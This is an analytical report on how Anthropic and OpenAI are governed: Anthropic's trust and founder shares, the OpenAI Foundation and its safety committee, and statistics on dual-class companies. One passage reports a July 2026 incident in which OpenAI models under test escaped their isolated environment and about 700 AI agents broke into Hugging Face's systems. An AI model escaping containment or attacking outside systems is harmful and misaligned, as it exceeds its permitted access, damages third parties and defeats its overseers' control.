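Suppose Anthropic's founders want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't order the company to stop, but they can ask the three directors they elected to vote against release, and replace any who refuse. If the three directors elected by shareholders vote for release, the seventh director decides. The trustees can replace that director only with the consent of a committee that the founders probably control. If the committee refuses, the decision may fall to the employees.

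An employee vote is an unusual check, and in some ways a good one. Employees know more about the models than any outside shareholder, and many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI risk. But managers hire, promote and can dismiss them, and employees who own ordinary stock would gain from a successful release. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's employees did the same, the trust would lose the dispute. If they sided with the trustees, the founders would be in a weak position, since a company can't easily build frontier AI against the wishes of its staff.

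The same rules would also let founders who wanted to delay a model resist trustees who wanted to release it. This matters because the trustees' lack of a financial stake doesn't guarantee that they will be more cautious than the founders.

### After the founders leave

When the Class F share ends, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. With seven directors, two groups will have two members and one will have three. One group will face election each year.

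Staggered director terms usually slow down a hostile buyer, but at Anthropic the trust already provides most of that protection. Someone who bought every Class A share could elect only a minority of the directors as long as the trust kept its rights. The staggered terms would matter more if the trust lost those rights.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. This would make control more durable in one respect than it is today, because the Class F share depends on the lives and careers of seven people, while the trustees can replace themselves indefinitely. Trustees serve one-year terms, but since they vote on one another's seats, a united group could stay for decades.

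### If the trust loses its share

The trust might lose the Class T share in several ways. Under the charter before the offering, the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholders could agree to convert it into ordinary stock. A supermajority of shareholders might remove the trust. A court might find a defect in the trust or in how it held the share.

KSL reports that Anthropic planned for this to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share reached someone with no commitment to the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose. But directors can meet their duty to balance profit against the public good in very different ways, and the independent body meant to make sure they took that duty seriously would be gone.

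If the trust's rights ended while the Class F share still existed, the founders would presumably elect the whole board. They would gain power this way, which is a reason to want an unusually high threshold for removing the trust. If the Class F share had already ended, ordinary shareholders would elect the whole board, and a buyer with most of the votes could take control after two annual elections.

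### Why Anthropic chose this structure

In its filing, Anthropic justifies the founders' share mainly by arguing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the share would help insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders previously had no extra votes. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, so the company settled the question before the public could buy shares.

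The share also lets the founders give away most of their wealth without losing control, as Facebook's abandoned plan of 2016 would have let Zuckerberg do. Investors usually worry when a controller has a tiny stake, but a small stake has an advantage for AI safety, because a founder with less to lose may find it easier to delay a profitable model. At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. Giving away 80% would leave about $4 billion, which is still a strong reason to want the company to do well.

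Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor interviewed by Ortutay, uses Twitter to explain the problem that benefit corporations are meant to avoid. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk in 2022, he says, they would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what the company seemed to be worth. Directors of a benefit corporation can weigh other interests against the price. Anthropic's trustees take this idea further because they have no financial stake. A buyer of Anthropic would also have to overcome the founders' majority of the general vote.

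### Objections

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics fit that description, although Anthropic says it wants expertise in AI safety among them. Paul Christiano, an original trustee and a leading researcher on AI alignment, left in 2024. The lack of technical expertise seems acceptable for routine oversight, since trustees mainly choose directors and can pay for technical advice. In a dispute over a dangerous model, though, Anthropic's own researchers would probably provide much of the evidence, and trustees who couldn't assess it themselves would have to decide whose advice to trust.

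Gadinis doubts that the trustees could impose their will even if they knew what they wanted. They can't make everyday decisions, and if they disagree with the directors, they have to make the effort to replace them and "may not be able to remove a majority". A director whom the trustees can remove may listen to them without being threatened. But that influence is weakest over the seventh director, whose vote matters most in a dispute.

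The trust's record suggests another weakness, which is that its right to appoint a majority of the board gives little protection while seats are empty. The trust left a board seat empty from May 2026 until at least October, and in 2024 it was slow to replace two of its own members. Perhaps suitable people were hard to find, since trustees and directors need to be well qualified and have no conflicts of interest with a company that does business across most of the economy.

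Other critics worry less about who holds the votes than about how those people will act when safety becomes expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly, and that competition from less cautious Chinese models could lead American companies to reconsider their safeguards. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own because it thinks a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. If the founders won't stop alone, protecting them from shareholders makes less difference to safety than it first appears, though Anthropic might be right that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

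Roberto Tallarita, a law professor who discussed the filing in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), argued after OpenAI's 2023 crisis that even creative governance structures struggle to restrain the profit motive. Anthropic's finances show why. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had about $131 billion on hand before the offering and, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), expected to keep about $117 billion of what it raised. Together, these sums cover less than a third of the commitments, so most of the money has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

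Suppliers without votes can still influence what Anthropic does. Zinner describes how Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay for its use, and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. The founders can ignore a shareholder resolution, but they still have to pay for computing power, so Broadcom doesn't need a vote to make a long delay painful.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that the structure concentrates authority over safety, access and acceptable uses in a small group, even if it also protects long-term research from demands for quick returns. Supporters can reply that Anthropic divides power more than SpaceX does. Musk's shares elect most of SpaceX's board, whereas Anthropic's founders share their board with directors from a trust that they can't simply outvote. That difference is real,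 but it gives no power to the people outside the structure who would bear most of the risk.

The demand for openness is the easiest to meet, because Anthropic could publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, as loops urges, without giving up any control. Gadinis expects the stock market listing itself to bring more information, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to keep their confidence. But investors may care more about how shareholders could end the trust than about how the public could enforce it.

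### Who can overrule whom

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders. But they can sue more easily than SpaceX's shareholders can. Delaware lets shareholders in a listed benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance profit and public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, a far smaller stake than the 3% SpaceX requires. Winning would still be hard, because courts generally accept the balance that informed and disinterested directors choose. People who own no shares can't bring such a case.

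The founders and the trust can obstruct each other, but neither can easily remove the other. The trust has no evident power to cancel the Class F share, and the founders have no published right to dismiss a trustee. In a dispute, the side that wins over the employees, or enough outside shareholders, would probably prevail. Anthropic therefore has some internal accountability while the founders stay, though no outsider can enforce it through a vote.

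That balance weakens after the founders leave. The trustees would choose most of the board and one another, and nobody would hold a founders' share to oppose them. Shareholders could try to remove the trust, but if the 85% threshold applies to all votes and not just those cast, owners of 15% could block the removal by not voting.

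## Legal documents: foundation ownership and OpenAI

OpenAI is already governed much as Anthropic will be once enough of Anthropic's founders have left. The directors of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoint the company's whole board and fill vacancies on their own.

### An owner that nobody owns

A founder permanently gives a foundation property and writes a charter that states its purpose. The foundation has no shareholders, and its board usually picks its own successors, so no bidder can buy a company from it without the board's consent.

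Denmark and Germany treat foundations as normal owners of businesses. Denmark has a separate statute for foundations that control companies, such as the one that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A government agency supervises these foundations, can remove directors who neglect their duties, and must approve changes to the charter. In Germany, state authorities recognize and supervise foundations, which can replace their purpose only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when they can no longer achieve the old one. German founders can also split voting rights from rights to profits. At the engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but doesn't vote them, and a separate partnership holds most of the votes.

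American states have no comparable system for foundations that own businesses. A charity is usually a nonprofit corporation or a charitable trust, and no specialized agency oversees how it runs a company. The board of a Delaware nonprofit can normally amend the charter on its own, including the purpose, but a court can stop it from diverting assets it received for the old purpose.

### Why American foundations rarely control companies

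The main obstacle in the United States is federal tax law. In the 1960s, members of Congress worried that rich families were taking tax deductions for gifts to foundations that then kept the family business under family control. Section 4943 of the tax code, enacted in 1969, generally limits a private foundation to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders own. A private foundation is typically a charity funded by one person, family or company. Its insiders include large donors, their relatives and the foundation's managers.

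If a founder's family owns 15% of a company's voting stock, the family's foundation can normally hold only 5%. The combined limit rises from 20% to 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess. After that it owes a tax of 10% of the excess stock's value, and 200% if it still doesn't sell. A founder with most of an AI company's votes therefore can't leave them to a private foundation and expect it to keep them. The cap also helps explain why Patagonia's owners put the voting stock in a purpose trust and gave the rest to a type of nonprofit that section 4943 doesn't cover.

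Congress made an exception in 2018, largely for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. To qualify, a foundation must own all of the company's voting stock and must not have bought it. The company must give the foundation nearly all its profit every year. The donor's family can't work for the company, and most of the foundation's directors must be neither relatives of the donor nor directors or officers of the company. A frontier AI company would struggle to meet these conditions, because it needs to reinvest its profits and raise money from outsiders.

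The cap in section 4943 covers private foundations, so it doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which despite its name is a public charity for tax purposes. That status also affects how much the Foundation has to spend. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, compares the Foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion in a year with the 5% of assets that a private foundation would have to pay out. On a stake worth close to $200 billion, 5% would be about $10 billion.

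If the Foundation became a private foundation, selling some of its ordinary shares probably wouldn't solve the problem. Treasury regulations measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, so a nonprofit that appoints the whole board could count as holding all of it. The 2018 exception wouldn't help either, because OpenAI has outside investors and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation would have to give up control or persuade the tax authorities that the company's business was charitable.

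A public charity normally has to show that enough of its support over a five-year period comes from the public. Large dividends from OpenAI could make that harder for the foundation, although gains from selling shares generally don't count in the test.

### How the Foundation controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware corporation without stock, according to the certificate of incorporation in a filing by OpenAI (2017). Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to let a for-profit company run the whole business and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education.

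The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the nonprofit losing control, and OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025. The reorganization took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the result. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the Foundation received 26% of its equity, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

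The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of shares, the Class N stock, rather than from these ordinary shares. Under the memorandum signed by OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them, for as long as it holds this stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, issue any new stock that carries a vote on directors.

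### What happens if the Foundation sells its shares

If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would still appoint every director, but those shares help protect its appointees. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a clause in the company's charter that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

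While the Foundation has 26% of the shares, its opponents need about 90% of the rest to reach the two-thirds of the total required to dismiss a director. If the Foundation had only 10%, they would need 74% of the rest, and if it had none, 67%. Investors with enough votes could dismiss a director they thought too cautious, but they couldn't install one of their own because the Foundation would still choose the replacement. Even so, directors who feared dismissal might pay more attention to investors.

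The Foundation would lose control if it gave up its Class N stock, and the ordinary shareholders would presumably then elect the company's board. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N rights. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court.

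The Foundation's control therefore has no end date, but its directors can end it. If a buyer offered enough money for charitable work, the directors could sincerely conclude that humanity would gain from the sale. A Danish foundation whose charter required it to keep its company would at least have to ask its regulator before selling.

### The safety committee's powers

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which Delaware accepted the new structure. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. An OpenAI director who votes to delay a dangerous model can therefore justify that decision to shareholders much more easily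 than a director at most companies could.

This is the best legal protection for caution in any of the AI company structures described so far, but it doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt releases. The California memorandum also promised the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell whether "safety and security" covers little more than releases or also includes how the company trains and tests models internally.

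An incident in July 2026 showed why the difference matters. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. The attack happened during a test, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. Not For Private Gain says the public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

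Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the committee had met no pushback. The public doesn't know why it requested the two delays or how long they lasted.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

When the new structure took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. As chair of the safety committee, Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but has no vote there.

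The Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, but because the two boards overlap, most of the people who hold that power would be deciding whether to replace themselves. As Foundation directors they serve the mission and the public, while as company directors they must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security. OpenAI promised both attorneys general that these directors would take annual training on the difference, which seems a modest remedy.

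OpenAI also promised that within a year a second Foundation director would stay off the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. In September, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, would join its board and the safety committee. He brings technical knowledge that few other candidates would have. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to fulfil the promise to Delaware. California's version of the promise refers to a "current" director, which Christiano was not when OpenAI signed it.

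### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the Foundation's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", who can't sue as a group. American law generally makes state attorneys general responsible for protecting their interests. An attorney general can ask a court to stop a charity from misusing its assets or to remove directors who breach their duties. A charity's own directors can usually sue as well, but members of the public can generally only complain to the attorney general. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that a group led by the San Francisco Foundation petitioned California's attorney general because it thought OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets.

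The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a large effect on OpenAI's reorganization. Kathy Jennings of Delaware spent a year reviewing it and hired independent financial advisers. She and Rob Bonta of California got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control and to make nearly identical promises to both states about the board, the mission and the safety committee. California also got a commitment to keep both headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' other duties.

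Jennings and Bonta had unusual leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction that either of them could have challenged in court. Day-to-day supervision is harder because the officials depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them, and a court would probably defer to directors who could show that they had considered the mission. The California memorandum does entitle the attorney general to meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, and to hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes. OpenAI can't cancel the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

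In September 2026, Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI potentially in breach of three promises: to consider only the mission in safety decisions, to give the Foundation enough resources, and to keep a majority of independent directors. The group, which has campaigned against the restructuring, listed most of the other promises as kept or presumably kept. It described no enforcement action by either attorney general over the three potential breaches. The officials may have found nothing wrong, or they may have been dealing with OpenAI privately.

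This supervision may be weak, but no public official has comparable authority over Anthropic's trust or Musk's shares in SpaceX. The supervision also has no expiry date, so an attorney general elected in 2060 could still sue the Foundation's directors if the Foundation still existed as a charity.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, tried to enforce its original purpose himself. He asked a federal court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

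The ruling removed a threat to OpenAI's structure without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk owns a competing AI developer through SpaceX, so he had commercial reasons to want OpenAI broken up. Courts restrict private suits over charities partly because of such motives. Still, the public learned about the safety committee's two delays only because Kolter testified in Musk's case. Neither attorney general had disclosed them.

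### Whether the Foundation is independent

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the two boards were nearly identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. In 2023, the board defied Altman and lost most of its members within days.

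The Foundation's staffing supports this view. As of September 2026 it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". The Foundation's finances may also discourage caution, since its warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold.

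Not For Private Gain suggests that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Supporters of those powers never intended that effect. The paper cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI considered special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, when Musk was trying to buy control. Because a charity can't be bought, the Foundation would in that case be a very good takeover defence for the current directors, who also choose their successors.

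OpenAI replies that the overlap is deliberate, because sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the nonprofit would both control the company and become a significant shareholder. Sharing directors makes some sense. Directors who attend the company's meetings know much more about it than a separate group of part-time volunteers would, and a nonprofit that constantly fought its company might lose the staff and investors it needs.

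Kolter's testimony that the committee delayed two models is the best evidence for OpenAI's side, because it shows the committee did more than approve whatever it received. But nobody has reported a case in which the Foundation overruled Altman on something he badly wanted. Until that happens, we can only guess whether the Foundation would act independently in a serious dispute. Christiano's appointment makes such a dispute somewhat more likely, though two directors without seats on the company's board can't outvote the rest.

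### The planned stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out listing that year, citing the work still to do on safety and alignment. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December 1 the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, and that weak investor demand had led it to lower its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

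A listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control, since new ordinary shares don't affect the Class N stock. But it would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary shares and make it easier for investors to remove directors. Because the Foundation appoints the whole board, OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company and could skip some stock exchange rules on independent directors. OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general would still require a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees for audit, pay and nominations.

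Investors or their bankers might press OpenAI to weaken the Class N rights before the listing. The Foundation would have to approve such a change and give California 21 days' notice, which would restore the strong position the attorneys general had in 2025. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will remain in force after the listing.

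## Statistics: what happened to trusts, dual-class companies and foundation-owned firms

OpenAI's nonprofit dates from 2015 and Anthropic's founder share is only months old, so nobody can measure how long either will last. Researchers have instead collected statistics on what happened to older trusts and companies with similar legal structures. Their figures suggest that founders rarely give up their extra votes but often lose control by agreeing to sell the company. There is much less evidence on whether entrenched control harms people outside the company.

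### How much money perpetual trusts attracted

Private trusts don't have to make public filings. In the 1990s England's Law Commission dropped the idea of a full economic study of the rule against perpetuities because it couldn't get enough data. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, partly filled this gap with the annual reports that American banks and other trustees file with federal regulators. They used these reports to calculate trust assets and the number of accounts in each state from 1985 to 2003. They compared changes in states that repealed the rule with changes in states that kept it, adjusting for population, income and other reforms.

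On average, repeal raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20%, and the size of its average account by about $200,000. Seventeen states repealed the rule in this period, which implies that roughly $100 billion moved to take advantage of repeal, about a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports. The 95% confidence interval for that total is $11 billion to $200 billion. Some of the money was probably in new trusts rather than existing ones that changed states, but the reports don't distinguish the two.

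State income tax made a large difference to what states gained by repealing the rule against perpetuities. States that repealed it and left outsiders' trusts untaxed gained between $7.5 billion and $14 billion each, depending on the calculation, while Sitkoff and Schanzenbach could detect no gain in states that taxed them. Maryland, for example, repealed the rule in 1998 but taxed the income of trusts that came from other states, and it never competed successfully with neighbouring Delaware, which left them untaxed.

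Clients who avoided Maryland because of an income tax probably cared more about saving tax than about permanent control. This fits the later finding by Schanzenbach and Sitkoff that repeal attracted no extra business before Congress created the generation-skipping tax. The $100 billion is therefore weak evidence that rich families wanted permanent control of companies. The data also don't show how long any trust was meant to last or whether it held a controlling block of shares. They leave out relatives who serve as trustees and trust companies that don't report to a federal regulator, either of which a founder with billions in one company's stock might well use.

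South Dakota's trust companies held $814 billion at the end of 2024, nearly five times as much as in 2014, according to state data reported by The Wall Street Journal and quoted in Dakota Free Press' *Tax Dodgers Stashing $814 Billion in South Dakota Trusts* (2025). American share prices nearly tripled over the same decade. If the 2014 assets had kept pace with the market, they would have reached a little under $500 billion, so new money probably accounts for much of the growth, but far from all of it.

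The South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026) counts 114 trust companies, 69 that serve the public and 45 that are private. The state had 22 trust examiners in 2025, up from eight a decade earlier, and it rated 11 of the companies below satisfactory in its latest ratings. Examiners mostly check whether a trust company is sound and follows the law, not whether it votes its shares wisely. South Dakota remains the largest market for chartered trust companies, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026), but Nevada is growing quickly. In April 2026, Nevada had 34 companies that serve the public and 12 applications pending.

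National totals are larger but harder to interpret. *Billionaire Enabler States* (Thomhave and Collins, 2022) estimates that Americans' trust assets rose from $678 billion in 1990 to $5.6 trillion in 2021, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Illinois had $1.1 trillion, about twice as much as South Dakota at the time. Chicago is a major banking centre, and much of the Illinois money is presumably in ordinary trusts that will end within a few decades. Nobody has published a count of perpetual trusts or of those that control a company.

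### How common high-vote shares have become

Dual-class companies are easier to count because they have to describe their shares when they go public, but the two best recent sources disagree. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a September working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, Adams and Ferreira (2026) put the proportion of new American listings with unequal votes at about 10% in 2000 and 35% in 2025. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) puts it at 6.6% in 2000 and 41.1% in 2025.

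Both start from Ritter's database, so the gap comes mostly from which companies they include. Adams and Ferreira leave out companies with an "Up-C" structure, which is popular for tax reasons. The original owners of an Up-C keep their stake in a partnership beneath the listed company and hold their votes in the listed company separately, which creates two classes of shares even when their votes match their stake. Adams and Ferreira do include companies that went public by merging with a listed shell, which raises money first and then looks for a business. These shells often have several share classes themselves.

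| Listings included | Dual-class, 2000–2012 | Dual-class, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and Ferreira, all listings | 14.3% | 41.6% |
| Adams and Ferreira, without shells | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Adams and Ferreira, main sample | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| Ritter, operating companies | 10.3% | 22.8% |

Over longer periods the two sources nearly agree. Single-year figures are unreliable because so few companies list each year. Ritter's figure for 2025 is 37 companies out of 90, so reclassifying five would change it by more than five percentage points. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) gives a third figure, almost 30% for 2017 to 2019, compared with Ritter's average of about 24% for those years.

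The trend is much stronger among large technology companies. Until 2014, technology companies were no more likely than others to have unequal votes. Dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the market value of technology companies in the main sample that went public in 2025. SpaceX and Anthropic listed too late for either dataset, but their founders followed what had become normal practice for companies of that size.

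Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, attribute the change to founders' bargaining power. In nearly 6,000 listings between 1994 and 2019, founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% to 19% of the total, while the share of other dual-class companies stayed about the same. Founders won more control when private investors had more money, presumably because founders could then delay listing. They were also less likely than other controllers to accept sunsets based on time or ownership. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observes the negotiations, but it suggests that founders are least likely to face limits at the companies investors want most. Frontier AI developers have raised more private money than almost any companies before them.

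### What happens to value as companies age

Most studies of dual-class companies measure what investors will pay for them, often using Tobin's *q*, a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. A high *q* means investors expect the company to use those assets well.

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) paired 563 dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2019 with similar companies that had one vote per share. As Adams and Ferreira report, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20 at the end of the year they listed, against 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted through the sixth year. From the seventh year, the dual-class companies traded at a discount of about 0.2 in *q*.

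Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened, usually because insiders had sold stock. Anthropic's founders would greatly widen that gap by giving away 80% of their shares. The study can't prove that extra votes caused either pattern. Investors may have been so keen on certain young companies that they paid high prices and accepted the founders' terms.

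Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern with a different method. They followed 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015 and looked at how share prices reacted when companies changed their voting structure. When young companies adopted unequal votes, their shares rose by about 3.5% more than expected, while shares in mature companies that did the same fell. When mature companies gave all their shares equal votes, their share prices rose by 4.4%, but young companies that did so gained nothing. As dual-class companies aged, their profit margins, productivity and innovation fell behind those of other companies. The main weakness is that companies choose when to make these changes, so a controller may give up extra votes just when the business has good prospects for other reasons.

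For a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, the staff of Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, examined 157 dual-class companies that had gone public over the previous 15 years. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose extra votes could last forever traded at a significant discount to those with sunsets. This is the most direct evidence for the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors wants. But companies choose whether to have a sunset, and founders who accept one may differ in other ways from founders who refuse. Also, relatively few of the 157 companies had been listed for seven years.

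A law that applies to every company avoids the problem that companies choose their own share structures. Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when they were common on the Brussels exchange, and Moortgat and colleagues (2025) studied how investors reacted. On the news, shares fell slightly in companies that had been dual-class since their founding and rose in those that had adopted unequal votes later. This broadly fits the American results, although Adams and Ferreira point out that the study doesn't account for share prices moving together when one law affects them all. The episode also shows that a legislature can end unequal votes throughout an economy.

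Dual-class companies did better in other data. Ritter studies 9,253 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2024, and calculates the return from buying their shares at the end of the first trading day and holding them for up to three years. Dual-class companies returned 29.5% on average and single-class companies 18%. The difference was greatest in technology, where dual-class companies beat the market by about 14 percentage points and single-class companies trailed it by about 15.

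Ritter's returns cover only three years, so performance could still decline after the seventh. They also don't adjust for other differences between founder-led companies and the rest, and a few very large gains can pull up an average. Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied larger companies, those in the Russell 3000 index, from 2001 to 2017. They found that investors in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than investors in one-vote companies without a controlling family. They interpret this as compensation for the risk that a family will take advantage of outside shareholders. Investors can earn high returns because they bought the shares at a low price, so high returns don't prove that entrenched controllers run companies well.

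Smart and colleagues (2008) studied 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, including 253 with dual-class shares. They found that the dual-class companies traded at a discount from the first day, whereas Cremers and colleagues found a premium. The difference may be because the dual-class companies of the 1990s included many subsidiaries that parent companies were selling off and relatively few founder-led technology firms. Adams and Ferreira conclude that research still hasn't settled whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value.

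On balance, extra votes seem to be worth more to investors when a company is young and its founder is still active. That supports time limits, but doesn't show very precisely how long they should be. Averages are a poor guide to any one company. Alphabet, for example, passed its seventh year as a listed company in 2011 and became far more valuable afterwards.

### How long founders keep control

Dual-class companies seldom give up unequal voting rights. Cremers and colleagues found that about 18% of those in their sample merged their shares into a single class within nine years of listing, most often between the fourth and sixth years. Kim and Michaely found that only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had done so by 2015. Two-thirds had some kind of sunset clause, but most of these clauses took effect only if the controller sold or transferred shares, so the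 controller could usually avoid triggering them.

Even these rates overstate how often founders give up their votes. Field and Lowry (2022) found that in about 22% of American dual-class listings from 1988 to 2017, a parent company was selling part of a subsidiary, often intending to sell the rest later. Within five years of listing, 30% of these subsidiaries had unified their shares and another company had bought 32%. For comparable dual-class companies without a corporate parent, the figures were 6% and 15%.

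A rough calculation shows how much those sales matter. If 6% of the remaining dual-class companies unify their shares and 15% are sold in every five-year period, 79% remain after five years, 24% after 30 years and about 9% after 50. Most dual-class structures in this example disappear within two generations, even though few founders give up their votes in any five-year period. The real rates surely change over time, and the calculation leaves out companies that fail.

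A company with unequal voting rights can still be sold if its controller agrees. Bauguess and colleagues (2012) followed 142 American companies that switched from one vote per share to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. By 2004 other companies had bought about half of them, the same proportion as among similar companies that hadn't switched. But sales may be much less likely to end founder control in frontier AI. Very few buyers could afford Anthropic or SpaceX, and competition authorities might block those that could. A purpose trust or foundation also has no heirs who want the money from a sale.

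Adams and Ferreira studied how long chief executives kept their jobs at American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, adjusting for those still in office when the data ended. Founders who were chief executive at the time of the listing could expect to spend 7.25 of the next ten years in the job at dual-class companies and 7.12 at others. The difference is about seven weeks, well within the margin of error. Non-founders left sooner at dual-class companies.

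Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) used a smaller sample, matching each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with two companies that had one vote per share. The typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 at the others, but only because the one-vote companies were twice as likely to be bought. Chief executives resigned or were replaced by their boards at about the same rate in both groups, and poor performance was about as likely to be the cause.

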